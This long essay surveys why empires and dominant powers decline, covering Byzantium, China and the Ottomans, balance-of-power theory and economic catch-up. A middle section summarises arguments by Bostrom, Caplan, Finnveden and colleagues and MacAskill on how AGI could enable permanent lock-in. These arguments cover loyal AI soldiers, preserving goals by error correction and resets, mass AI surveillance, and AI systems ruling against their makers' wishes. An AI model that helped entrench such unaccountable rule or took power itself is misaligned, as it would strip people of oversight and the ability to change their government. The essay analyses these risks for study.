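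Examinations cannot fully explain China's unity, since the country was unified in 221 BC and again in 589 without them. The Mongols completed their conquest of China in 1279 but did not hold regular examinations until 1315. The examinations also did not help a ruling family once it had lost power. They were better at preserving ideas. In 1313 the Mongol court made the philosopher Zhu Xi's commentaries the standard for candidates, and they remained the standard under the next two dynasties until the government abolished the examinations in 1905.

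The Ottomans gave up most of Hungary in 1699, but their empire lasted another 223 years. They raised money by selling lifetime rights to collect taxes. In 1826 Sultan Mahmud II destroyed the janissaries, an infantry corps that had deposed several sultans, and replaced them with a new army.

Reform alone would probably not have saved the Ottomans. In the 1830s the sultan's own governor of Egypt, Muhammad Ali, twice defeated his armies, and foreign powers intervened both times to keep the dynasty on its throne. In 1854 Britain and France went to war with Russia on the Ottoman side. Each power feared what the others would gain if the empire collapsed, so their rivalry kept a weak state alive, though rivalry tends to wear down a leading one. The empire still lost some control over its finances. After the government defaulted in 1875, it had to let a council that represented mainly European bondholders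 collect several of its taxes. The Ottomans lost what remained of the foreign protection when they entered the First World War on Germany's side, and Britain and France divided most of their Arab provinces after the war.

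## The view that an AI ruler would escape the usual causes of decline

Byzantium, imperial China and the Ottomans lasted by reorganising themselves, but each still had enemies it could not eliminate. A third group of writers, few of them historians, thinks advanced AI could let a ruler last far longer without any change of aims. They ask whether the things that ended earlier regimes would still happen.

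### Bostrom's singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and controls the main features of its territory, such as taxation. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a machine that is far more intelligent than people and that nobody could overrule. The Roman Empire would not qualify, because it could not command the Parthians.

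Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, notes that when a state is badly run, rivals often overtake or invade it, some of its people leave, foreign techniques spread into it, and reformers at home point to countries that do better. People living under a bad singleton, a single power that governs the whole world, would have none of these sources of hope. Bostrom concludes that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and similar technologies let it stop every internal challenge.

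This view is partly true by definition, since a world order that could not fend off threats would not be a singleton. It is harder to say whether any real government could acquire that ability and keep it for a thousand years.

### Caplan on succession and richer neighbours

The economist Bryan Caplan drew a similar worry from twentieth-century history. In extracts from his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), which he posted on the economics website Econlib in 2005, he observes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Soviet killing fell greatly after Stalin died in 1953, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death in 1976, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives and began to introduce markets. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany after twelve years.

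Caplan asks whether these regimes were bound to be short-lived or merely unlucky. He thinks a totalitarian party needs successors who believe in it as fiercely as its founders did. If it isolates them from the world, the country falls behind its rivals. If it lets them travel and read foreign research, they see that people elsewhere are richer and freer, and some lose faith. Caplan therefore fears any technology that solves the succession problem, and any move towards world government, which would leave successors no freer country to compare with their own.

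Caplan made the point more bluntly on Econlib (2010), writing that the Soviet Union fell because Mikhail Gorbachev's generation was not ruthless enough, and that Stalin in Gorbachev's place would have killed a few million people and kept power. According to the podcast of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours (2018), Caplan saw an 80 per cent chance that a Stalin who never aged would still be ruling Russia. That implies a yearly chance of losing power of about one in 300. If the chance were one in a hundred, Stalin's odds of lasting until 2018 would be only about even.

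Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, disagreed with Caplan on the same podcast. His analysis indicates that the average dictator would rule only about four years longer if nobody aged. The two views can be reconciled. Most dictators lose power before old age can kill them, so a longer life would not help them much, but Stalin and Mao had crushed their rivals and died in office.

Caplan's cases show regimes becoming milder, not losing power. The Soviet Union remained a superpower for more than three decades after Stalin's death, and China became much stronger after Mao's. North Korea also fits his dilemma badly. Power there has passed from father to son twice, and the present ruler went to school in Switzerland, but the regime has hardly softened.

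On Econlib (2008), Caplan quoted his chapter's estimate of a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He admitted that this involved guesswork. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (2024), a profile for 80,000 Hours, Stephen Clare puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 per cent, also from a very rough calculation. But he thinks AI could solve the succession problem, because a regime could write its ideology and aims into a system that it never has to replace.

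### Four old causes of instability

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman develop that idea at length in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*. They describe four things that have brought down governments or changed their aims, and argue that each could stop once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists.

Foreigners are the most obvious danger. The Spaniards and their local allies ended the Aztec empire when it was about a century old. Outsiders can also unsettle a country without conquering it. Japan had almost given up guns, but it rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A government that covered the whole world would have no foreigners to fear, though Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such a government would be feasible if enough of the world wanted it.

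Rulers also age and die. Medicine might end ageing in people, and AI systems would not age. An AI system with copies in many places would also survive accidents and assassins.

New technology can change what a society values. Farming drew people into larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such changes would stop once people had invented everything important. Finnveden and colleagues think new technology might stop mattering much earlier, because a coalition that already dominated the world and had as many loyal AI workers as it wanted could beat any group that a new invention favoured. No rival state would be left to catch up in the way Gilpin described.

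The last danger is rebellion. Rebels can win if soldiers and police join them or stand aside, or if they defeat forces that stay loyal to the government. AI soldiers that shared the government's aims would not defect or stand aside, and a large enough advantage in strength would prevent rebels from defeating the government's forces.

The points about ageing and disloyal soldiers would also apply to a ruler who governed one country among many, but the rest of the argument applies mainly to a government that already dominates the world.

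### How a goal could stay the same

A government that nobody can overthrow may still change its mind, so Finnveden and colleagues first consider how to store its goals. Writing preserves only a little of what a person thought. For example, nobody can ask the Bible's writers about technologies they never imagined. But a government could keep a copy of an AI system that had spent years discussing hard cases with the government's founders. It might even keep digital copies of the founders' brains, if anyone learns to make them.

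Stored data decays, but error correction can make up for this. Suppose a government keeps three copies of a file, each copy has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong in a year, and the copies fail independently. Once a year it compares them, accepts what the majority say and replaces any copy that differs. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies fail in the same year:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03 per cent.

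Three copies are thus more than thirty times as reliable as one, though over a thousand years the government would still have about a one in four chance of losing the file. With eleven copies, the chance of losing it in a million years would be below 0.05 per cent. The copies need yearly repair, because without it more than half would probably be wrong after seventy years. They must also fail independently, because adding copies doesn't protect against a fault they all share. Finnveden and colleagues would spread the copies around the world so that one earthquake or meteor could not destroy them all.

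Error correction preserves a goal as written, but an AI system has to keep learning to govern, and learning might change what it wants. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting systems to an earlier state. Suppose the founders banned weapons of mass destruction, and two centuries later somebody invents a machine that can make both medicines and poisons. The government could start several fresh copies of the original AI, explain the machine to each in a different order, and let them compare their conclusions. If the copies could not agree, the government could choose a safe option, such as keeping the machine locked away, and avoid raising the question again.

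For routine work, the government could periodically reset each system to a well-tested state. An AI engineer that needed years of experience could work under less experienced copies of itself, which would have to approve every design. The government could also test its systems in simulated crises and try to read their internal computations for signs of disloyalty.

A government that was still worried could ban philosophy that might unsettle its values, or halt technological progress. This would be safe only if it had no rivals. A country that stopped all research while others continued would face Caplan's dilemma again.

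### Doing without human supporters

Earlier rulers depended on people who could refuse to work or fight. If AGI can do every task a government needs, from commanding troops to running power stations, people can no longer bring the government down by going on strike. They would have to attack it, and the government could watch for signs of an attack.

In the extreme case, Finnveden and colleagues imagine one loyal AI system watching each person all the time. They note that renting as much computing power as a human brain probably uses cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people constantly would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times what the whole world produced in 2022. However, the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between six and three hundred every ten years. Even at the slowest of those rates, the surveillance would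 cost about $19 trillion a year after two decades, and the world economy might be much larger by then.

Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a government would need to go so far. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival army, and from settling other planets without permission. They are most uncertain here about cybersecurity, because a hack might do more damage in a world with one centre of power than in a world with many.

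### What they assume, and how sure they are

The argument depends on solving the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems that reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. Nobody has solved it yet. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only an easier version. The systems would not have to be more capable than people, and they could be slow and expensive, because a dominant government could ban any competing AI. Their values would only have to be close to those of their makers, who might prefer a near match to leaving everything to their great-grandchildren.

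Finnveden and colleagues also assume that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance and wants to keep it. They expect that AI systems with other goals will probably end up ruling if the alignment problem proves too hard, but they do not discuss whether that rule would last. Their case therefore covers people who rule through obedient AI and AI systems that people have deliberately put in charge, but they say much less about an AI that took power against its makers' wishes.

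They describe the arguments about storing goals and fending off threats as solid. They are less certain about alignment and preventing values from drifting, because they cannot show that they have found every way values might change. Still, they think it more likely than not that an institution could remove almost any internal source of drift it wanted to. They are most confident that a government could last for millions of years on Earth, since it could give up growth and new technology for stability. They think alien civilisations would be the most likely to disrupt such a government over trillions of years.

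### MacAskill on how likely this is

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill accepts Finnveden and colleagues' argument and asks how likely something like this is to happen. He imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind to a computer, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if no outsider interfered, though Finnveden and colleagues warn that copies of one person might fight, since each would care about its own happiness.

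He also thinks a future dictator might not need to watch anyone. If most of the population were AI systems, and their makers could choose what the systems wanted, the dictator could have them built to sincerely approve of the regime.

MacAskill's argument does not always require a single world government. If defending territory became much easier than attacking it, several powers could each keep their own share permanently. He suggests that the distances between stars might give defenders a lasting advantage, unlike castles and trenches, which worked only until attackers found ways to overcome them.

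He judges it "reasonably likely" that events within our lifetimes will have such lasting effects. He expects the variance in the value of possible long-run futures to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. One of his reasons is that people in power have often tried to entrench themselves or their beliefs. His examples show that such attempts are common, but they are mixed evidence that the attempts succeed. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, began a persecution that wiped them out, but Stalin's own party denounced him three years after his death.

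MacAskill adds that a government could secure its power in stages, without a permanent solution at the start. It might secure its power for ten years, use those years to secure another twenty, and then another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each stage had a 95 per cent chance of success, the government would have about a 60 per cent chance of completing ten stages, which would take more than ten thousand years. If the risk stayed at 5 per cent a stage, the government would eventually fall, but if the risk halved with each new stage, it would have about a 90 per cent chance of never falling.

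## Do rivals combine against a dominant power?

Most arguments that an AI could rule permanently assume it has no rivals left. Earlier dominant powers nearly always had rivals, and if those rivals had reliably joined forces, no state could have stayed dominant for long. The political scientist Christopher Layne described a "seemingly ironclad rule" that hegemons provoke the other great powers into combining against them, and then lose. The rule fits Europe since 1500 fairly well, but fits much less well elsewhere.

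### Why states might combine

Kenneth Waltz gave the standard argument in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No government stands above states to protect them, so each has to protect itself. If one becomes much stronger than the rest, it could conquer them, whatever it intends now. The others therefore have a reason to balance, which means arming or allying against the strongest or most threatening power. *Grand strategy* (McCallion 2024) distinguishes internal balancing, in which a state builds up its own strength, from external balancing, in which it finds allies.

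Waltz thought a balance of power could form even if no government wanted one. He compared states to firms, whose competition pushes prices down even though none of them wants low prices. Kaufman and colleagues quote him as writing that "hegemony leads to balance" and that it has done so in every century we can consider.

In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Stephen Walt argued that states ally against threats, and that a state's power is only part of what makes it threatening. Its distance, ability to attack and apparent intentions also matter. During the Cold War, for example, Western Europe allied with the United States, the richer and stronger superpower, because the Soviet army was in the middle of Germany and the American homeland was across an ocean.

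### What a coalition has to overcome

Suppose a leader has 25 per cent of all the power in a group of states, and five rivals have 15 per cent each. Any two rivals together outmatch the leader. If the leader conquers one rival and can use all of that rival's strength, it has 40 per cent, and three of the remaining four must combine to outmatch it. After a second conquest it has 55 per cent, and the last three rivals have 45 per cent between them.

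| Leader's share | Rivals left, with 15% each | Rivals needed to outmatch it | Rivals it must keep neutral to be safe | Or rivals it must win as allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 40% | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 55% | 3 | All 3 fall short | 0 | 0 |

After two conquests, no alliance could stop the leader, though almost any could have before. The rivals would do best to act early, but that is when it is hardest for them to tell that they need to.

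When the leader has 40 per cent, any three of the four rivals are enough, so each would like to be the one that stays at home. If two try this, the coalition fails. Economists call this a collective action problem. Geography makes it worse, because a distant state can expect the leader's neighbours to fight whether or not it helps them. A very small state may submit, since its few soldiers would not change the result.

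The table also assumes that allies fight as hard together as they would alone. According to *Coalition Strength Depends on Effort, Not Just Military Size*, Brenton Kenkel and Kristopher Ramsay argue that coalition members hold back because they hope to rely on their partners and because they compete with them. If each of the four rivals committed only two-thirds of its strength, together they would only match a leader with 40 per cent.

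Allies also have reason to distrust one another, because the strongest member of a victorious coalition may become the next danger. A leader can exploit this distrust by offering one rival a piece of another's territory, or by promising to leave a third alone until later. It has fewer rivals to win over as its share of power grows. At 25 per cent it would have to keep four of the five rivals out of the fight, which would take many concessions. At 40 per cent it needs to keep out only two, or persuade one to change sides.

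### The European coalitions

Between 1500 and 1945, four powers or dynasties came close enough to dominating Europe to alarm most of the others, and Germany did so twice. None of them kept that position.

Catholic France feared the Habsburgs enough to side with Muslim and Protestant powers against them. In the early sixteenth century, the Habsburg emperor Charles V ruled Spain, the Low Countries, Austria and much of Italy, which left France almost surrounded. The French king allied with the Ottoman sultan and let an Ottoman fleet spend the winter of 1543–44 in the port of Toulon. In the following century, France paid Protestant Sweden to fight the Habsburgs in Germany, and joined the war openly in 1635.

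France then became the leading power on the continent. Louis XIV faced a coalition of England, the Dutch Republic, Austria, Spain and Savoy from the late 1680s, and another from 1701, after his grandson inherited the Spanish throne. Britain and its allies fought the second war to keep France and Spain apart. But in 1711 their own candidate for the Spanish throne unexpectedly inherited Austria, so outright victory would now recreate the empire of Charles V. Britain made peace with Louis in 1713 and left Spain to his grandson, on condition that the two crowns never be united.

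Napoleon came closer to success than Louis did, because the other powers took so long to combine. Prussia stayed neutral for a decade and accepted Hanover from him, then fought in 1806 and lost most of its army in a single day. Russia became his ally in 1807, and he married an Austrian archduchess in 1810. When he invaded Russia in 1812, Austrian and Prussian troops marched with him. Russia, Prussia, Austria and Britain all fought him at once only after he had lost most of his army there. *By Land or by Sea* (2025) points out that Britain was the only great power that belonged to every coalition against France.

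This record shows why governments paid so much attention to alliances. Brooks and Wohlforth note that before 1945, gaining or losing one great power as an ally mattered far more than anything a state could do to strengthen itself in the short run. When Austria joined the war against Napoleon in August 1813, it shifted the odds against him within weeks.

Germany faced France, Russia and Britain in 1914, and the United States from 1917. In 1939 Joseph Stalin agreed with Hitler to divide Poland, and the Soviet Union supplied Germany with oil and grain until Germany invaded in June 1941. By then France had surrendered. Britain would probably not have defeated Germany without the Soviet Union and the United States, and Germany brought both into the war by invading one and declaring war on the other.

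In most of these wars, countries at the edge of Europe or beyond it supplied much of the strength that stopped the leader. Kaufman and colleagues credit the historian Ludwig Dehio with the explanation that Europe stayed divided because, whenever one state threatened to dominate the centre, powers such as Russia and later the United States intervened from outside it. If Dehio was right, Europe's balance depended partly on outside powers, and a leader whose reach already covered the whole system would not face the same danger.

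### Why sea powers met less resistance

Britain was the leading naval and commercial power for most of the two centuries before 1914, yet the continental powers rarely combined against it. To find out whether this was typical, Jack Levy and William Thompson compared the strength of Europe's leading land power since 1495 with the alliances that other great powers formed against it, in a study published in 2005. *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson, 2007) summarises their finding that great powers regularly balanced against land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but not against weaker leading powers.

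Levy and Thompson (2010) then asked the same question about the leading sea power over the same five centuries. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, they found that coalitions against it were much less frequent. The coalitions also became fewer and smaller as power at sea became more concentrated, the opposite of what Waltz's argument would suggest. Great powers allied with the leading sea power more often than against it.

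Levy and Thompson's explanation is that a large army can invade a country, depose its government and annex its territory, whereas a navy can ruin its trade but can't occupy its capital. Sea powers have also usually wanted access to markets more than land in Europe. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010), they quote the British writer Norman Angell, who asked in 1915 why the world feared German militarism and not British "marinism". He answered that sea power did not take away other peoples' political freedom. People in India and Ireland would have disagreed, but Levy and Thompson are concerned with how great powers treat one another.

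The leading sea power was not always safe. During the American War of Independence, France, Spain and the Dutch Republic all fought Britain, while Russia organised a league of neutral states to resist British searches of their ships. No other great power helped Britain, and it lost thirteen colonies. But its enemies did not destroy its navy or invade it, and within ten years it was again at the centre of a European coalition, against revolutionary France.

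In 2011 David Blagden objected that being an island might explain the difference better than sea power does. An island state is hard to invade, needs only a small army, and can invade others only by sea. Its neighbours would have less to fear from it even if its navy were weak. The Dutch Republic, which is on Levy and Thompson's own list, helps separate the two explanations because it was the leading sea power for much of the seventeenth century but had a long land frontier.

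The Dutch case offers some support to both sides of the argument. In 1672 France, England and two German bishops attacked the Republic together, which suggests that a strong navy gave little protection to a country that armies could invade by land. But France was by then a greater danger to Europe than the Dutch were, and within two years Spain, Austria and Brandenburg had come to the Republic's aid. The Dutch case alone cannot settle the argument, and the American case cannot either, because the United States is both the leading sea power and separated by oceans from every other great power.

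### When balancing failed outside Europe

Most theories of the balance of power come from studying Europe, which is only one system of states among many. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) tested the theory on eight other cases in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*. The cases span more than two thousand years, from the ancient Middle East to East Asia before 1900. They found that balancing often failed and that one state frequently came to dominate. Kaufman and colleagues counted decades in a larger set of historical systems and found that lopsided distributions of power were about as common as balanced ones.

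The eight cases are not a random sample, so we cannot use them to estimate how often balancing works in general, but they are enough to refute a claim about all centuries. Wohlforth and colleagues argue that domination becomes likely when the leader can govern what it conquers well enough to add the new territory's strength to its own, as the leader did in the example with percentages, and when no strong newcomer arrives from outside.

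A coalition against Assyria, in what is now northern Iraq, worked for a while and then dissolved. In 853 BC the kings of Damascus, Hamath and Israel led an alliance of about a dozen rulers against the Assyrian army at Qarqar in Syria. They stopped its advance and fought it off several more times over the next eight years. Around 842 the king of Damascus died, and a usurper took his throne. The other rulers would not fight beside him, and Israel was soon paying tribute to Assyria.

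Assyria had its own troubles for several decades after that. Then Tiglath-Pileser III, who became king in 745 BC, replaced many local kings with governors, built a larger standing army and deported conquered peoples to make revolt harder. Damascus and Israel tried to form another alliance and attacked Judah, apparently to make it join. Judah's king, Ahaz, sent silver and gold to Assyria and asked for help. The Assyrians destroyed the kingdom of Damascus in 732 and took most of Israel's land, and within about ten years they had abolished Israel too. Ahaz had saved his kingdom from its neighbours, but an Assyrian army devastated it in 701, after his son rebelled.

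A coalition eventually brought Assyria down. Babylonia, which had revolted against it many times, joined forces with the Medes from the Iranian highlands, and they sacked the Assyrian capital in 612 BC. Civil war had weakened Assyria, and the Medes had been too divided to threaten it during most of its rise. Balancing succeeded about 130 years after Tiglath-Pileser took the throne, much too late to save Damascus and Israel.

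In ancient China, balancing eventually failed completely. Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* compares the Chinese states between 656 and 221 BC with Europe between 1495 and 1815. For the first three centuries, as in Europe, several Chinese states tried to dominate the others, but coalitions or the costs of expansion stopped each of them. Qin, a poor state in the west, started only 11 of the 161 wars that involved great powers.

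From 356 BC, Qin's rulers reorganised the state. They gave land to registered households, taxed them heavily, and extended their administration down to individual villages. They conscripted men throughout the country, rewarded soldiers for victories and punished them for retreating. Over the next 135 years Qin started 51 of the 95 wars involving great powers and won 47 of them.

The six other leading states responded with an alliance only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances, and the other three beat Qin but did not follow up their victories. In the same period, Hui counts 27 wars in which the six attacked one another. They had some reason not to unite against Qin, because for a long time it was not obviously the greatest danger. Until about 288 BC the eastern state of Qi was at least as strong, and in 284 a coalition crushed Qi, which had been the state best able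 to resist Qin.

Qin used false promises and bribery to divide its rivals. In 312 BC it offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is a few hundred metres) if he would abandon his alliance with Qi. He broke the alliance, but Qin gave him only six *li*. The king attacked in anger, lost badly and gave up land of his own. In 247 BC, an alliance under a general from the state of Wei defeated Qin. Qin then bribed officials at Wei's court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne, and his king dismissed him. The states never formed another effective alliance against Qin, which had conquered them all by 221 BC.

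These tricks worked partly because conquest made Qin stronger. It took nearby land first and used it as a base for the next campaign, so it did not have to supply armies across all of China. Hui argues that European rulers more often weakened themselves as they expanded. They hired mercenaries, borrowed at high interest and sold public offices to people who kept part of the revenue. If a conquered rival held 15 per cent, as in the earlier example, Qin could add most of that to its own strength, whereas Philip II of Spain might have added only a few per cent and gone further into debt.

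States trying to balance one power can also help a worse one dominate them. Around 201 BC, the kings of Macedon and Syria were threatening the smaller Greek states, so Rhodes and Pergamon appealed to Rome. The Romans defeated both kings within twelve years, and by 146 BC they had taken control of Greece themselves.

Some coalitions outside Europe did succeed. When Persia invaded Greece in 480 BC, Athens and Sparta put aside their rivalry and drove it out. But the victors' monument at Delphi named only 31 of the several hundred cities in the Greek world. Argos stayed neutral, and Thebes fought for the Persians.

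Daniel Nexon, a political scientist at Georgetown University, reviewed this and related research in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* and concluded that the evidence rules out the stronger versions of the theory. He thinks there is a case for a weaker version, in which the pressures Waltz described are real but need not produce a balance. The Chinese and Assyrian cases fit this version well, because states formed alliances against the leader, but too few joined and the alliances broke up too soon.

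### Balancing against the United States since 1991

After the Soviet collapse, no great powers formed a military alliance to contain the United States. Robert Pape and others argued in 2005 that governments were instead engaged in "soft balancing", using diplomacy, international institutions and economic policy to make American military action harder. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, for example, France, Germany and Russia opposed it at the United Nations, and Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops attack from Turkish soil, but the invasion still went ahead.

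Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander replied that such behaviour was "identical to traditional diplomatic friction" (quoted by Kaufman and colleagues). Governments often obstruct one another's policies without trying to change the distribution of power. In 1956 the United States used financial pressure to force Britain and France to withdraw from the Suez Canal, and nobody calls that balancing against Britain. If France and Germany had thought American power itself was the danger in 2003, they would have had reason to rearm, but neither raised its military spending much. Nexon observed on Duck of Minerva that scholars took up the idea partly because the lack of ordinary balancing was a problem for the theory. Lieber and Alexander seem to have had the stronger argument.

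China is a clearer case. It has built the world's largest navy by number of ships, and the Pentagon estimates that its stock of nuclear warheads grew from just over 200 in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024. Much of its new equipment would be useful mainly for keeping American forces away from Taiwan. This is internal balancing in Waltz's sense, though China would probably have bought more weapons anyway because its economy had grown so much.

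Russia and China declared a friendship with "no limits" in February 2022, but they have not promised to defend each other. China has sold Russia electronics and machine tools that help it make weapons for the war in Ukraine, but has not sent troops. North Korea did send troops, after signing a defence treaty with Russia in 2024. These governments want to weaken the United States, but each has mostly pursued its own aims close to home.

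Shifrinson's case against unipolarity, on the Cato Institute's website, rests partly on the claim that the existence of balancing, not its intensity, shows how power is distributed. The historical cases make this hard to accept, because Chinese states formed eight alliances against Qin while it was conquering them, and European states kept fighting Napoleon while he was winning. Balancing shows that some states feel threatened and think resistance is worthwhile, but judging whether resistance will work still requires comparing the two sides' strength.

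Toft, in *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity*, accepts that theorists in Waltz's tradition may have been right to predict the return of rivalry between great powers. But Waltz himself wrote in 2000 that the theory cannot predict when a new balance will form, so China's rise could still be taken as support for it even after thirty years without a coalition. Layne made a prediction in 1993 that was easier to test, that new great powers would end unipolarity between 2000 and 2010, and they had not done so by 2010. Levy and Thompson's account explains more of what happened. States near China and Russia fear their armies more than they fear the American navy, so Japan, Australia and Poland strengthened their ties with Washington, and Finland and Sweden joined NATO after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

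The second Trump administration has tested this by threatening allies as well as rivals. In April 2025 it announced tariffs on almost every country. The European Union, Japan, China and others together accounted for most of the world's trade, but they bargained separately rather than retaliating together. Japan and the European Union each accepted a tariff of 15 per cent on most of their exports to the United States that summer, and Japan also promised to finance $550 billion of investment there. Both depended on American troops for protection, which made it risky to fight over trade.

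China did retaliate, matching American tariffs and restricting exports of rare-earth metals, which American carmakers and weapons manufacturers need. In October 2025 the two governments agreed to a truce. The truce gave other countries evidence that resistance could work, but few of them control anything the United States needs as badly as it needs those metals.

India moved a little way towards China and then back. In August 2025 the United States raised its tariff on many Indian goods to 50 per cent, partly because India was buying Russian oil. Prime Minister Narendra Modi visited China that month for the first time in seven years. In February 2026 the United States agreed to cut the tariff to 18 per cent. An alliance between India and China was never very likely, because they have a disputed border where their soldiers killed one another in 2020.

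European governments came closest to acting together over Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark that President Trump wanted the United States to own. In January 2026 several of them sent small numbers of soldiers there, and Trump threatened eight countries with new tariffs. The European Union prepared to retaliate, share prices fell, and within days he withdrew the threat. The United States had threatened to take an ally's land, which Levy and Thompson say leading sea powers usually avoid.

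Even so, the Europeans did not leave NATO or look for an alliance with China. At a summit in The Hague in June 2025, NATO members had promised to raise spending on defence and related needs to 5 per cent of national income by 2035, mainly because they feared Russia and because Washington had demanded it. But stronger European armies would also make Europe less dependent on American protection, which would make it easier to refuse Washington's next demand.

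## Do followers overtake the leader in wealth and technology?

A rival can overtake the leader without allies by outgrowing it. The United States passed Britain in manufacturing in the 1890s without fighting it, and Britain had earlier passed the Dutch Republic in both wealth and industry. But the Soviet Union and Japan both seemed likely to overtake the United States, and neither did.

### Why a follower can grow faster

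A follower can copy what the leader had to invent. The leader pays for the failed experiments as well as the successful one, while the follower can buy the machine or hire somebody who knows how to build it. In *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run* (2026), Buera, Kornejew and colleagues measured how much countries rely on such copying. They used language models to identify about 54,000 inventions in Wikipedia, with the date and country of each. Over the past three centuries, one or two countries with less than a tenth of the world's people produced half of the inventions, but economic output was spread much more evenly. Between 1950 and 2000, output per person rose roughly sixfold in China and elevenfold in Japan, although neither invented much for its size.

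A follower also has less money invested in old factories. A firm that has already paid for its factory will keep it open as long as running it costs less than building and running a new one. In the late nineteenth century, many British firms kept making soda by the old Leblanc process in works they already owned, while German firms were building plants for the cheaper Solvay process.

Finally, a follower may have more people or land than the leader. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so it can match American output when it produces a quarter as much per person.

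Being behind is not enough for a country to catch up, however. China had more foreign technology to copy in the 19th century than ever before, yet its share of world manufacturing fell from 33 per cent in 1800 to 6 per cent in 1900, according to Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*. Buera and colleagues estimate that barriers to adopting foreign techniques explained nearly nine-tenths of the variation in output per head between countries by 1900. Bénétrix finds that less industrialised countries generally tended to catch up in manufacturing only between 1920 and 1990, most strongly from 1950 to 1973.

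### How long catching up takes

If both economies grow at steady rates, the time until they are equal is:

years to parity = ln(leader's size ÷ follower's size) ÷ (follower's growth rate − leader's growth rate)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A follower half the leader's size that grows 3 percentage points faster needs 0.693 ÷ 0.03, or about 23 years, to catch up. If it grows only 1 point faster, it needs about 69 years.

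Growth rates rarely stay steady for that long, because a follower that grows by copying has less left to copy as it gets closer. Suppose the follower's 3-point growth advantage shrinks in proportion to the remaining gap, measured in logarithms. After 23 years it would have reached about 77 per cent of the leader's size, and it would never draw level. Copying can therefore explain why followers narrow the gap, but not why they overtake. To overtake, a follower needs more people or resources, or it has to do something new that the leader is not doing.

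### From the Dutch Republic to Britain and the United States

In 1700 the Dutch produced about 50 per cent more per head than the British, according to figures from the economic historian Angus Maddison reproduced in *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993). Britain and Ireland had more than four times as many people, so their total output was already larger. The English adopted Dutch methods, especially after 1689, when a Dutch prince became their king. His government began to raise long-term loans in the Dutch way, though it took decades to borrow as cheaply as the Dutch. By 1820 the British also produced more per head than the Dutch.

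Economic historians disagree about when each follower overtook the leader. In *Changing Economic Leadership* (2013), Frankema, Woltjer and Smits compared what workers in each industry produced around 1910. They concluded that Britain had passed the Dutch in the late eighteenth century, about fifty years earlier than Maddison's later figures indicate, and that American incomes had rivalled Britain's well before 1900.

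The shift in manufacturing is easier to date. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated each country's percentage share of world production:

| Country | 1880 | 1900 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 22.9 | 18.5 | 13.6 |
| United States | 14.7 | 23.6 | 32.0 |
| Germany | 8.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 |

A separate estimate in Fordham University's *Modern History Sourcebook* puts Britain's share in 1913 at 14.0 per cent, which is very close.

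These figures offer a test of the catch-up formula. Between the early 1870s and 1913, industrial output grew about 2.0 per cent a year in Britain, 4.3 per cent in Germany and 4.8 per cent in the United States, according to indices by W. Arthur Lewis on a University of Toronto website. From these rates and the 1880 shares, the formula predicts that the United States would pass Britain in about 1896, which agrees with the table. It predicts that Germany would pass Britain in about 1923, but Bairoch's figures put Germany slightly ahead by 1913. His figures imply a gap between German and British growth rates about one percentage point wider than Lewis's, enough to move the date by more than a decade.

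Germany's total industrial output was larger than Britain's in 1913 only because Germany had more people. On Bairoch's index of industrial output per head, which Macmillan also reproduces, Germany rose from 25 in 1880 to 85 in 1913. Britain grew much more slowly, from 87 to 115, but was still ahead. The United States rose from 38 to 126, so by 1913 it led Britain per head as well as in total.

The Americans also did more than copy. Around 1900 an American factory worker produced at least twice as much as a British one, Frankema and colleagues report. The gap in average income was smaller, partly because farming, where output per worker was low, employed only 12 per cent of British workers but a third of American ones. Crafts finds that Britain's productivity growth fell in the 1870s and did not recover as electricity and modern chemicals spread, while Germany's growth sped up.

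### Keeping techniques secret

Britain tried to stop others from copying it. In 1718 Parliament made it a crime to recruit skilled craftsmen to work abroad, and from 1774 it banned the export of textile machines. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had been an apprentice in an English cotton mill, sailed to New York without revealing his trade. He rebuilt water-powered spinning machines largely from memory and had them running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. Two decades later the Boston merchant Francis Cabot Lowell toured the mills of Lancashire, went home and had a mechanic build a power loom. Parliament let craftsmen leave freely from 1824 and lifted the ban on exporting machines in 1843.

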